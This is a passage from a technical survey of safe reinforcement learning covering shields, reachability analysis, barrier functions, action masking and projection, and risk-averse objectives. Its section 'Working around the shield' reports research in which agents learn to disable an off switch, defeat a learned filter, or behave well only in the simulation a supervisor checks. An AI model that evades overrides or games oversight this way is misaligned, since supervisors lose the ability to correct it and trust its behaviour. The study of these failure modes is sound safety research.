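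A third option is to decide in advance which room's deadly door the agent may use. Heck and colleagues build such shields from records of the agent's behaviour, adding one recorded choice at a time as long as the total risk stays within the limit. They change the shield only between runs, because a shield changed after the agent had entered a room could allow the deadly door in whichever room that was.

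Allowing actions that carry even a small risk can lead to violations. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents that trained on slippery ground next to lava had a few violations with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Most physical systems move continuously rather than in cells and steps. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability extends the backward computation to continuous positions and speeds. It also gives each state a number that measures how safe it is, instead of labeling it safe or unsafe.

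The calculation starts from a margin ℓ(x), such as the distance between the cart and the edge, which becomes negative when the cart goes over. The value V(x) is the smallest margin that will occur if the agent does its best and the disturbance does its worst. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, write it as a calculation that runs backwards from the last step K, where the value is simply ℓ(x):

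V(x, k) = min( ℓ(x), maxₐ min_b V(f(x, a, b), k + 1) )

Here a is the agent's action, b is the disturbance and f gives the next state. The inner part finds the agent's best action against the worst disturbance. Because of the outer minimum, a failure along the way still counts even if the agent ends up somewhere safe. For the cart at d = 6 and v = 3, the value over a long enough period is 3 on a dry floor and 1 on a slippery one. If the cart accelerated on the dry floor, it would reach a state with value −4 and be certain to fall.

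In continuous time, the steps become infinitely short and the calculation turns into a differential equation. Bansal and colleagues give it in this form:

∂V/∂t + maxₐ min_b ∇V · f(x, a, b) = 0

Now f is the direction and speed at which the state changes, and ∇V describes how the value varies between neighbouring states. This version of the equation covers only failure at the end of the period. To cover failure at any time, it needs an extra condition that keeps V from rising above ℓ.

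The method works for almost any smooth dynamics and for regions of any shape, and it provides both the safe region and a policy that keeps the system inside it. The designer needs the equations of motion and a bound on the disturbance. The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because the standard way to solve the equation is to calculate V at every point of a grid. With 100 points for each state variable, the cart's two variables need 10,000 points, and a drone with ten variables would need 10²⁰. There are shortcuts for special cases such as linear systems, for which *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) replaces the grid with geometric shapes that it moves back through time, so that the computation grows only in proportion to the number of time steps.

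Another way to avoid the grid is to train a neural network to approximate V. Feng and colleagues did this for problems with up to 80 state variables. They also trained a safety filter for a small racing car. The filter takes in more than 16,000 measurements at a time, and it avoided collisions in real time on a physical car.

A network does not provide the hard guarantee, however, because it can assign a positive value to a state from which failure is certain. In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) warn that learned approximations can make the safe region too large, and they add a check that provides a probabilistic guarantee. *ConDR* (2026) trains the network to overestimate the dangerous set, so that errors are more likely to block safe actions than to permit dangerous ones. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement,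 Pierro and colleagues (2026) search for states that the network wrongly treats as safe and train it further on them. Their filter had no violations in real racing experiments. These results are encouraging, but the experiments tested only the states the car visited, and a guarantee must hold in every state.

### Checking one action at a time

An agent only needs to know whether the action it is considering is safe, not the whole safe region. Set-based reachability checks this by calculating forwards from the current state. In the check that Krasowski and colleagues describe, the program calculates a set that contains every state the action could lead to, then does the same for a planned sequence of further actions. The action passes if all these sets avoid the undesired states and the last one lies inside a small region that the designer already knows to be safe.

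For the cart, the small region can be all states in which it stands still on the platform, and the plan can be to brake until it stops. On the slippery floor at d = 6 and v = 3, braking at once takes the cart 3 to 5 cells, so it stops with 1 to 3 cells left and braking passes the check. If it first holds its speed, it travels 6 to 9 cells. It might stop on the last cell, but it could also go over the edge, so holding its speed fails the check.

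The calculated sets may be larger than the true ones, which makes them easier to compute. With larger sets, the check may reject a safe action, but it never passes an unsafe one as long as the model covers everything the real system can do. The check can also reject a safe action because the plan is poor. If the plan were to brake only on every second step, the cart would fail the check in many states where full braking would have saved it.

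### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* describes the safe region with a formula, so the program doesn't have to look ahead at all. The designer finds a function h(x) that is zero or positive inside the region and negative outside. At each moment, the program then permits only actions for which

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is a function that the designer chooses, with α(0) = 0, and that grows with h. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. The closer the agent gets to the boundary, the more slowly h may fall, and on the boundary it may not fall at all. The agent therefore never crosses it.

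Suppose the delivery robot drives towards a kerb d metres away at v metres per second and can brake at up to 2 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is v²/4, so h = d − v²/4 is a suitable function. At 4 metres per second, the robot needs 4 metres to stop. With α(h) = h, the condition works out as follows:

- At 12 metres, it may accelerate by up to 2 metres per second squared.
- At 6 metres, it has to brake by at least 1.
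- At 4 metres, it has to brake as hard as it can.

If h were simply the distance d, the robot could reach a point where no action meets the condition, because d falls at the robot's current speed and the brakes need time to change that speed. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) identify this as the main difficulty in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*. A formula that describes where the obstacles are does not guarantee that an agent with limited brakes or motors can avoid them. The designer has to include the stopping distance in h, which means working out the safe region by hand.

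Using a suitable function takes very little computation. In many systems, including most vehicle models, the action enters the equations of motion linearly, so software can find the closest permitted action by solving a quadratic program, a standard type of optimization problem. If the model includes a bounded disturbance, the condition can allow for it. But Krasowski and colleagues note that suitable functions are hard to find, especially when obstacles move.

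### Simulating a backup policy

Several recent methods avoid both the grid and the search for a formula. They start with a backup policy and a small *base set* of states in which the agent can stay safely forever. For the cart, the backup policy could be braking, and the base set could be the states in which the cart is standing still. The program simulates the backup policy from the current state. If the agent would reach the base set within time T without entering an undesired state on the way, the current state is safe.

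The states that pass this test form a safe region, even though no program ever writes them down. The simulation also provides a barrier function:

h(x) = the smaller of (the lowest safety margin along the simulated path) and (the margin by which the path ends inside the base set)

For the cart, braking is the best possible backup policy, so a long enough simulation finds the entire safe region. A simulation of only two steps rejects every state with a speed of 3 or more, even a thousand cells from the edge, because the cart needs at least three steps to stop. Too short a horizon makes this region too small, whereas stopping the backward computation too early leaves dangerous states in its safe set.

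Kim and colleagues point out another reason why these methods can be too cautious. The methods test the backup policy instead of what the agent plans to do. Suppose the delivery robot approaches a kerb and is about to turn away from it. If the backup policy is to brake in a straight line, the simulated robot may go over the kerb, and the program intervenes although the turn would have been safe. A method called gatekeeper reduces this problem by simulating the agent's plan for a while before switching to the backup policy. The robot is allowed to turn if it could brake safely afterwards.

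A better backup policy also enlarges the region. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) train one in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, PS2-RL, has two phases. In the first, an agent learns to reach the base set as quickly as possible. Its reward is βᴺ if it arrives safely after N steps, for some β between 0 and 1, and zero if it fails. Inside the base set, a simple, provably safe controller takes over. In the second phase, another agent learns the task, and a final layer of its network changes each action to the closest one that meets the barrier condition.

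The method doesn't require a proof that the learned backup policy works everywhere, because any state from which the policy crashes in simulation doesn't count as safe. A poor backup policy therefore shrinks the safe region without making it unsafe. Yun and colleagues prove that if the agent starts inside the region and the model is exact, the agent stays safe whatever the task policy proposes, including during training.

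They first tested the method on a simple vehicle with three state variables, few enough that a grid is still practical. They ran a longer simulation than in their other tests, and on the cross-section they examined, the method's region covered 98.18% of the one computed with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

The harder test used a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables: three for position, three for velocity and four for orientation. Its task was to fly a vertical loop that peaked 3.5 metres above the ground, but the ceiling was at 3 metres, so it could not follow the path exactly without a violation. Yun and colleagues trained each method ten times and tested every policy in 1,000 flights.

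| Method | Flights without a violation | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL with a learned backup policy | 100% | 0.59 m |
| PS2-RL with a hand-designed backup policy | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Switching to a backup policy when the next step fails the check | 100% | 1.99 m |
| Hand-designed barrier function | 100% | 3.71 m |
| High penalty for violations | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Limit on expected cost (CPO) | 70.0% | 10.62 m |

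The learned backup policy could recover from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for the hand-designed one. Near the ceiling, it could recover from 69.3%, compared with 35.5%. This probably explains most of the difference in position error, because the learned policy let the quadrotor fly closer to the ceiling before the program had to intervene. When Yun and colleagues added a wall on each side, the method still had no violations, and the position error rose to 0.74 metres.

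The flights were safe because of the final layer, not because of what the agent had learned. When Yun and colleagues removed the layer after training, no flight was safe. When they added it only after training, every flight was safe, but the tracking errors were 41% to 45% larger. The layer is fast enough for real-time use, since each decision for the quadrotor took 0.62 milliseconds on a graphics processor. Training took about 13 hours, most of it for the second phase.

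The amount of computation now depends mostly on the number of simulated points and safety rules, and it no longer grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In exchange, the method needs an accurate model of how the system moves. The proof assumes that the model is deterministic, and the quadrotor flew only in simulation, under the same known dynamics that the safety check used. Its perfect record is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a gust of wind that the model leaves out. Yun and colleagues say the next steps are to handle uncertain dynamics, include safety rules that depend on perception, and test on real hardware.

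## Enforcing the limits while the agent learns

Once a program can identify the permitted actions, it can hold the agent to them by masking, replacement or projection, the three categories Krasowski and colleagues use. All three give the same hard guarantee that the agent will stay in the safe region, provided it starts there and the world model is correct. The choice among them affects which actions the agent can try and how well it learns its task.

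### Masking, replacement and projection

*Masking* removes the forbidden actions before the agent chooses. If π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, the masked policy picks each permitted action with probability

π(a|s) / (sum of π(a′|s) over all permitted actions a′)

and every other action with probability 0. Suppose the delivery robot stands at a kerb and would turn right with probability 0.5, turn left with probability 0.3 and wait with probability 0.2. If turning right would take it over the edge, the mask changes these probabilities to 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

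Some agents learn a value for each action instead of a probability. With a mask, such an agent takes the permitted action with the highest value, and when it explores, it picks at random among the permitted ones. The program must check every action at every step, so computation grows in proportion to the number of actions.

*Replacement* lets the agent choose freely and swaps the action if it isn't permitted:

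executed action = a if a is permitted, otherwise ψ(s)

The replacement rule ψ can draw a permitted action at random or use a backup policy. At the kerb, a random draw splits the 0.5 probability of turning right equally between the other two actions, so the robot turns left with probability 0.55 and waits with probability 0.45. If the backup policy is to wait, the robot turns left with probability 0.3 and waits with probability 0.7. A backup policy is useful when time is short, because the program needs only one safe action instead of the whole permitted set.

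*Projection* picks the permitted action that is closest to the agent's choice:

executed action = the permitted action â with the smallest distance to a

Projection to the nearest permitted action works for quantities such as a steering angle or a motor speed. For example, if an action can be any number from −1 to 1 but only those from −0.5 to 0.5 are permitted, projection changes a proposed 0.8 to 0.5 and leaves a proposed 0.3 unchanged. It may not work for a choice between turning and waiting, because there is no obvious distance between the two.

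Krasowski and colleagues also propose a mask for actions of this type, which squeezes the full range into the permitted one:

executed action = (a − A_min) · (P_max − P_min) / (A_max − A_min) + P_min

A_min and A_max are the ends of the full range, and P_min and P_max are the ends of the permitted range. A proposed 0.8 becomes 1.8 · 1/2 − 0.5 = 0.4. The mask also changes actions that were already permitted, so 0.3 becomes 0.15. Both ranges must have the same centre. If the permitted range were −0.5 to 1, the mask could use only −0.5 to 0.5, excluding a third of the permitted actions.

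The methods also lead to different exploration. Suppose an agent picks uniformly at random from −1 to 1 and the permitted range is −0.5 to 0.5. Under projection, it executes exactly −0.5 or 0.5 half the time, whereas random replacement and the continuous mask spread its actions evenly over the permitted range. Krasowski and colleagues found that actions at the edge of the permitted set often leave few permitted actions at the next step, so an agent has very little choice after several projections in a row. Small numerical errors can also prevent the program from finding any permitted action, so projection often needs a backup policy.

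Alshiekh and colleagues place a shield either before the agent, where it removes forbidden actions from the agent's options, or after the agent, where it replaces a forbidden choice with a permitted one. A shield placed after the agent also works with a finished policy that can't be changed, and the agent needs no information about the shield. The agent can submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield executes the highest-ranked permitted one, to reduce interference.

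### What the agent records after an override

A learning agent stores the state, action, reward and next state at each step. After an override, it could store the action it proposed or the one that replaced it. Suppose the delivery robot proposes to accelerate towards a kerb, but the shield makes it brake, and it receives its usual reward of −1 for the time step. Krasowski and colleagues describe four possible records for such a step.

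| Record | What the agent stores | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Own action | Accelerate, −1 | The agent credits accelerating with the result of braking, so it has no reason to stop proposing it |
| Own action with a penalty | Accelerate, −1 minus the penalty | The agent learns to avoid overrides, but it now pursues a different goal |
| Executed action | Brake, −1 | The result belongs to the action, but the agent learns nothing about its own proposal |
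| Both | Accelerate with the penalty, and brake with −1 | The agent learns about two actions at once, one of which it didn't choose |

Recording the executed action suits some learning algorithms better than others. *Off-policy* algorithms can learn from actions that another policy chose, but *on-policy* algorithms, such as the widely used proximal policy optimization (PPO), assume that the agent's current policy chose the stored actions. If the agent's policy almost always accelerates at the kerb but the stored action is braking, that assumption is false and the updates can be wrong.

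Recording the agent's own action avoids this problem, but the record then doesn't show that the action was overridden. Adding a penalty for the override supplies that information. A penalty that is too small has little effect, while one that is too large may teach the agent to stay away from the limit even where the task requires it to go close.

### Why projection can stall learning

Projection causes another problem because many proposals lead to the same executed action. In the example above, proposals of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 all become 0.5 and earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025).

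Replacing forbidden actions with permitted ones matters most for actor-critic algorithms. The critic estimates the return that follows each action, and the actor shifts the policy in the direction that raises this estimate. Suppose the limit is 0.5, the best action is 0.2 and the actor currently proposes 0.8. The robot executes 0.5 for every proposal above the limit, so an accurate critic gives all of them the same estimate. The actor then has no direction in which to improve, so it keeps proposing 0.8 and the robot keeps executing 0.5. With several controls, the actor can still improve along the boundary of the permitted set but not towards it.

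The designer can treat the projection as part of the environment or as part of the policy. In the first case, the agent has no information about the projection, and the critic has to learn its effect from data. The critic's estimates are flat only to the extent that they are accurate, and inaccurate estimates may happen to move the actor in the right direction.

If the projection belongs to the policy, it forms the last layer of the network, as in the quadrotor controller of Yun and colleagues. The learning algorithm then calculates the direction of improvement through that layer:

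effect of the proposal on the return = effect of the executed action on the return × effect of the proposal on the executed action

For any proposal above 0.5, the last factor is exactly zero, however good or bad the critic is.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that both designs have the same best achievable return. They also prove that the two designs make identical updates for algorithms whose policies choose actions at random and whose critics estimate the value of states instead of actions. The designs can differ for deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in a given state. In experiments, aliasing did more harm when the projection was part of the policy.

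The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, such as w · (proposed action − executed action)², with a weight w that the designer chooses. If w = 1 and the executed action is 0.5, the penalty is 0.09 for a proposal of 0.8 and only 0.01 for a proposal of 0.6, which again pushes the actor towards the permitted range. A constant penalty would be the same for both proposals and leave the estimate flat. This fits earlier studies cited by Markgraf and colleagues, in which agents with proportional penalties often did better than agents with constant penalties or none. One of those studies used physical quadrotors.

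When the projection is part of the policy, subtracting a penalty from the reward doesn't remove the zero gradient. Markgraf and colleagues therefore train a second critic that predicts future penalties directly from the agent's proposals. With suitable remedies, safeguarding the policy matched or outperformed safeguarding the environment across a range of tasks. However, safeguarding the policy requires more computation, while a safeguard in the environment works without changes to the learning algorithm.

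### Early experiments with shields

Alshiekh and colleagues compared agents with and without a shield on several tasks:

- **Grid worlds.** A robot had to visit coloured areas in a fixed order. In one grid, it also had to avoid walls and could not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. In a larger grid, it had to avoid walls and another moving agent. Only the agents without a shield ever received negative rewards, and the shielded agents tended to learn faster.
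- **Driving.** A simulated car learned to drive clockwise around a block. Without a shield, it was still crashing at the end of training. With a shield, it never crashed and learned faster.
- **Seaquest.** In this Atari game, a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield also stopped it from surfacing without any rescued divers while it still had enough oxygen. The shielded agent broke neither rule, and its score was about the same as without a shield.
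- **Water tank.** All the agents learned the best way to control the valve described earlier, but the shielded ones needed significantly less time.

Ranked lists explain some of the faster learning. If all three actions on a list are forbidden, the agent can update its estimates for those three and the one the shield executed in a single step. In the larger grid, only an agent that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty for overrides found the best path, and the others settled on worse ones.

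These results show that a shield does not have to slow learning, but the conditions were favourable. The shields for the grid worlds used an exact model of the environment. In Seaquest, the agent's only input was the screen, while the shield read the depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator. A shield for a real submarine would have to rely on instruments, which can give wrong readings.

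### A benchmark of the three methods

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection in a benchmark published in 2022 and revised in 2023. The two tasks were to balance a pendulum upright and to hold a simulated quadrotor steady while random disturbances pushed it. The quadrotor could only tilt and move within a vertical plane. All methods used the same safe region, so differences in the results came from how each method applied the limits.

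They tested two versions of PPO, one for continuous and one for discrete actions, and the off-policy algorithms TD3, SAC and DQN. They trained each configuration ten times with different random seeds. None of the restricted agents violated the limits, but the unrestricted agents did so during training in both tasks, even after their learning had levelled off.

Averaged over the five algorithms, replacement earned the most reward on the quadrotor task and relied least on the safety check. Recording the agent's own action with a penalty worked best, earning even more reward than the average unrestricted agent. Recording the executed action improved results with projection but worsened them with replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that this is because replacement changes the action more, so the executed action is less likely to be one the agent would have chosen.

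The harm was greatest with on-policy learning. Discrete PPO with random replacement earned −0.42 in test flights when it recorded the executed action, and the shield overrode it in 82% of steps. When it recorded the action it had chosen, with a penalty, it earned −0.11 and needed almost no overrides.

The algorithms differed widely, which the averages don't show. The table gives average rewards for three of the five algorithms over 30 test flights after training. Values closer to zero are better.

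| Algorithm | Violation rate without restriction | Reward without restriction | Random replacement with penalty | Projection with penalty | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | 0.94 | −0.86 | −0.28 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete actions | 0.00 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.24 | −0.25 |
| TD3 | 0.95 | −0.90 | −0.21 | −0.22 | −0.16 |

Masking came last with both versions of PPO and first with TD3. Many differences between methods are also no larger than the variation within a method, where the standard deviation was as high as 0.14. So the ranking is weak evidence for any particular algorithm. Unrestricted discrete PPO had no violations in its test flights, which shows that an agent can learn to be safe without restrictions, but it had to violate the limits during training to learn this.

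Both tasks also reward the agent for staying near a safe resting point, so safe behavior usually performs well. In tasks where safety and performance conflict, such as driving quickly through traffic, the three methods might rank differently.

Later work gives another reason not to dismiss projection. Krasowski and colleagues report using a constant penalty, which in theory gives an actor no direction to improve in. Their figures fit this explanation. With projection, the penalty reduced overrides from 46% of steps to 2% for discrete PPO, which learns about each action separately. It made little difference for the three algorithms with continuous actions, where overrides fell from 47% to 44% for PPO and from 52% to 49% for SAC, and stayed at 26% for TD3. A proportional penalty might have brought projection closer to replacement.

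The benchmark's practical advice still seems reasonable. Replacing unsafe actions with those of a backup policy and adding a penalty is simple to build and was among the best methods. Masking suits agents with few discrete actions, and projection suits designers who already have a barrier function.

Projection can also help when no world model is given in advance. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to draw a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable actions in each state, and project the agent's choice to the acceptable side. On a cart that balances a pole and a simulated two-legged walker, the method had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than established safe learning methods, with equal or better performance. The method learns both the boundary and the world model from data, so it provides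 no hard guarantee.

### When limits exclude the best policy

A shield may forbid an action that the policy with the highest return requires. A rule about sequences of actions can sometimes avoid this problem where a fixed ban would not, as with Chen's wheeled robot.

Chen's method can enforce such a rule without knowledge of the environment. But checking in advance whether the agent can still reach the best policy requires a deterministic, fully known environment. Chen suggests using the check when a teacher with a complete model of the environment guides a student agent that doesn't have one.

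If the best policy is dangerous, the designer wants to exclude it, but the agent should still be able to find the best policy within the limits. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that it can. They treat the environment and the shield together as a new Markov decision process, so any algorithm that converges in ordinary Markov decision processes also converges in this one. For this to hold, the agent generally has to observe the shield's internal state, such as the timer for the valve. If the shield sometimes picks replacement actions at random, the probabilities must not change over time.

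The objection is stronger when the limits are stricter than safety requires. For example, if the cart's floor is always dry, the extra stopping distance for a slippery floor restricts the cart for no benefit. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overcautious check could leave a car standing at the side of the road forever. The agent can't correct such a mistake by learning, because it never tries the forbidden actions. Somebody has to improve the model or show that the disturbances are smaller than the designer assumed.

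### Working around the shield

An agent that loses reward through overrides might learn to avoid them in ways the designer didn't intend. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies when this happens. It adds a function P(a | π, s) to the usual decision problem, which gives the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. This function can represent a shield, and because it can depend on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting it act.

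They identify two ways an agent can work around overrides. It can steer towards states where overrides are rarer, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can also shape its policy to avoid triggering them, for instance by behaving well only in tests.

Whether an agent learns to do either depends on how its algorithm estimates the future:

- **Q-learning** updates its estimate for an action using r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. It counts that action even if a supervisor would block it. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best without overrides, so it has no incentive to avoid them.
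- **Virtual Sarsa** uses the value of a next action drawn from the agent's own policy. It converges to the same result as Q-learning.
- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the value of the next action that is actually executed. It takes later overrides into account but ignores the current one, so it has an incentive to steer away from states with overrides.
- **Evolution strategies** try out whole policies and favour those with the highest total reward. They have an incentive to use both workarounds.

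Langlois and Everitt tested this in a small environment where an agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality. It has a 10% chance of ending up in the one it didn't choose. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, but the agent can exploit a flaw in the reward to earn 1 or 3 instead, respectively. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, and the agent receives −3.

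Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. The last column shows the average reward that follows from these rules.

| Algorithm | Choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit the flaw, and the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit the flaw, and the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
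| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits the flaw | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task honestly would earn 1.8 on average. The evolution strategy earned more by behaving well only in the simulation that the supervisor checked. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are preferable despite their low reward, because these algorithms make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

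But ignoring overrides isn't always desirable. In another test, an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its actions then became random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, though they left the off switch alone in a separate test. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch.

The designer can influence this by choosing which action the agent records. In these experiments, the agents recorded the action that was executed. According to Langlois and Everitt, Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky if it recorded the action it chose instead, because the random movements would then look like part of the environment. The same change would presumably give it a reason to disable the off switch.

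The proof for Q-learning doesn't fully apply to shields. It requires the agent to take every action in every state infinitely often, which is impossible if a shield always blocks some of them. Masked Q-learning also differs from the version in the proof, because it considers only permitted actions when it estimates future reward. The agent may therefore prefer states where the limits are looser. This does little harm if those states really are safe, but it could be dangerous if the agent can reach them by covering one of the shield's sensors. The designer would then have to treat a covered sensor as an undesired state.

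Some shields are also easier to fool than others. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter. A check based on a world model depends only on the state and the proposed action, so the agent gains nothing by making its policy look harmless. The agent can still exploit errors in the model or the sensors, and training will tend to teach it to do so if that leads to more reward.

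### Relying on the shield

An agent can also come to depend on overrides. The agent may never learn to brake if the shield always brakes before the kerb and the agent records only its own action. For example, Yun and colleagues trained quadrotor policies with a safety layer, and none of the policies' flights was safe without it.

Dependence on the override is a problem mainly when the override will be removed after training, for example when a person supervises a car in training but not on the road. Penalties can reduce the dependence, as they did for discrete PPO in the benchmark, but they don't reliably remove it. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that even an agent penalized for every override may propose forbidden actions when training ends, so they keep the shield active after training, whichever record the agent uses.

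## Choosing a risk-averse objective

A shield limits what an agent can do but leaves its goal unchanged. A designer can instead change the goal so that the agent has a reason to avoid dangerous actions it could still take. A *risk-averse objective* is a training goal that gives bad outcomes more weight than the plain average does. Different risk-averse objectives can lead to different decisions, even in a very simple choice.

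Suppose the delivery robot must choose a route for one trip. Route A leads through the crowd and earns 100 points with probability 0.95. Otherwise somebody damages the robot, and it loses 200 points. Route B avoids the crowd and always earns 70 points. Route C also avoids the crowd and usually earns 70, but with probability 0.05 a generous customer raises the total to 1,000. Route C never earns less than Route B, and the robot risks damage only on Route A.

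The table shows how many points each route is worth under each objective, rounded to whole numbers.

| Objective | What it measures | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | The plain average | 85 | 70 | 117 |
| Worst-case return | The lowest return that can occur | −200 | 70 | 70 |
| Robust mean | The lowest average if the 5% could be anything from 1% to 15% | 55 | 70 | 79 |
| Exponential utility, β = −0.001 | An average that gives slightly more weight to low returns | 83 | 70 | 101 |
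| Exponential utility, β = −0.01 | An average that gives much more weight to low returns | 33 | 70 | 75 |
| Mean minus variance | The average minus 0.01 times the variance | 42 | 70 | −294 |
| CVaR at 10% | The average of the worst 10% of outcomes | −50 | 70 | 70 |

### Risk from chance and risk from ignorance

The 5% chance of damage could mean two things. Somebody in the crowd might damage the robot at random on one trip in twenty. Or the crowd might be either harmless or certain to attack, with the designer 5% confident that it will attack. The returns for a single trip have the same probabilities in both cases. But in the second case, the first trip shows whether the crowd is harmless, so if the robot comes back undamaged, every later trip is safe, whereas in the first case every later trip carries the same 5% risk.

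Researchers call uncertainty from chance *aleatoric* and uncertainty from ignorance *epistemic*. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reviews 72 papers and uses this distinction to define types of risk. Its example of risk from ignorance is a hole that an agent could fall into. An agent that always moves as it intends can avoid the hole once it has enough experience, but if it sometimes slips at random, some risk remains however much it learns.

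A risk-averse agent can still ignore the uncertainty in its own estimates. Suppose it estimates the odds from experience and treats the estimate as exact. If the true risk of damage on A is 5%, the agent has a 36% chance of making 20 trips without any damage. If it has no damage, it estimates that A always earns 100, and any objective it calculates from that estimate ranks A above B.

### The worst possible return

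The most cautious objective scores a policy by the lowest return that can occur. *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Heger, 1994) gives an early algorithm for learning with this objective. In an example from Heger that García and Fernández reproduce, one policy earns 311 points on average but can earn as little as 44, while another always earns 310. (Both also receive the same small later reward.) An agent that maximises the mean chooses the first policy, risking 266 points to gain one on average, whereas one that maximises the worst case chooses the second.

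Heger's algorithm changes the Q-learning update to

Q̂(s, a) ← min( Q̂(s, a), r + γ · max Q̂(s′, a′) )

This rule keeps the lowest result so far, whereas ordinary Q-learning moves its estimate part of the way towards each new result. The estimates have to start high because the rule can only lower them. If the estimate for route A starts at 1,000, the first undamaged trip lowers it to 100 and the first damaged trip lowers it to −200. It then stays at −200, no matter how many undamaged trips follow.

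The agent doesn't need to know any probabilities, but a single rare bad outcome can rule out an action forever. García and Fernández report that Gaskett tested the algorithm in 2003 on a task with a cliff and partly random outcomes. He found that it was extremely pessimistic, which could do more harm than good. This is probably because a long enough run of bad luck can take the agent over the cliff from almost anywhere. Nearly every action then has the same worst case, so the agent has no reason to prefer walking away from the edge to walking along it.

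Gaskett proposed a compromise, in which the agent learns from

r + γ · ( (1 − β) · max Q(s′, a′) + β · min Q(s′, a′) )

With β = 0, this is ordinary Q-learning. With β = 0.5, if the best next action is worth 100 and the worst is worth −200, the agent values the next state at −50. In his experiments, β = 0.5 was as pessimistic as Heger's rule, although the agent sometimes reached the goal.

Heger also proposed ignoring the lowest returns, as long as their total probability is less than α. This excludes the freak results, but it can also exclude the damage the agent should avoid. With α at 10%, the damage on route A is rare enough to ignore, so A is valued at 100 and ranks above B.

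### The worst of several models

*Robust optimisation* addresses ignorance. The designer specifies a set of world models that could be true, and the agent looks for the policy whose average return is highest under the least favourable model:

max over policies π of ( min over models p in the set of the average return of π under p )

If the probability of damage is p, route A earns 100 − 300p on average, which equals B's 70 at p = 0.1. If a few records show only that p is between 1% and 15%, A's lowest possible average is 55, so the robot takes B. If further records narrow the range to between 3% and 8%, A's lowest possible average is 76, so the robot takes A.

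The agent therefore becomes less cautious as it learns more, which doesn't happen when the objective is the worst possible return. But it accepts any risk that is worth taking on average. Even if it knew that exactly 8% of trips through the crowd ended in damage, it would still choose A.

The result depends on which models are in the set. The agent can be too confident if the set leaves out the true model, and A scores −200 again if the set includes a model in which the crowd always attacks. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), the agent forms the set from the models it finds most plausible and can defer to a mentor.

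### Exponential utility

Exponential utility uses every possible return but gives low ones more weight. The value of a policy with return R is

(1/β) · ln E[ exp(βR) ]

where E is the average and β is negative for a cautious agent. (The 2015 survey by García and Fernández uses both sign conventions, so a positive β means caution in one of its definitions and risk-seeking in another.)

With β = −0.01, an undamaged trip on route A contributes exp(−1) = 0.368 and a damaged one contributes exp(2) = 7.389, about twenty times as much. The average is 0.95 · 0.368 + 0.05 · 7.389 = 0.719. Its logarithm is −0.33, and dividing by −0.01 gives 33. The agent therefore values route A the same as a guaranteed 33 points, called A's *certainty equivalent*. With β = −0.001, the certainty equivalent is 83, and the agent prefers A to B. Its preference switches to B when β falls below about −0.0046.

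For values of β close to zero, the formula is approximately

mean + (β/2) · variance

García and Fernández conclude that methods of this type all associate risk with variance. This is accurate only when the agent is mildly cautious. The variance of A is 0.95 · 0.05 · 300² = 4,275. At β = −0.001, the approximation based on variance gives 82.9, close to the exact 82.7. At β = −0.01, it gives 63.6, while the exact value is 33.0, because the exact objective now gives rare large losses much more weight than the approximation does.

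The designer has to choose β to fit the units of the reward. If every reward becomes ten times larger, the same β makes the agent ten times as cautious. Points the agent already has don't affect its choices, because adding 1,000 to every outcome adds 1,000 to every certainty equivalent.

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* points out that there is no obvious way to learn with exponential utility without a world model. Its alternative, as García and Fernández describe it, gives more weight to worse-than-expected results than to better-than-expected ones. If bad surprises counted three times as much as good ones, the estimate for route A would settle at about 59, and the robot would take route B.

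*Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, the number of samples any algorithm needs grows exponentially with |β|/(1 − γ), even with a simulator that can be queried for any state and action. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes this ratio ten times larger, so an agent needs especially many samples to learn strong caution over a long future.

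### Mean minus variance

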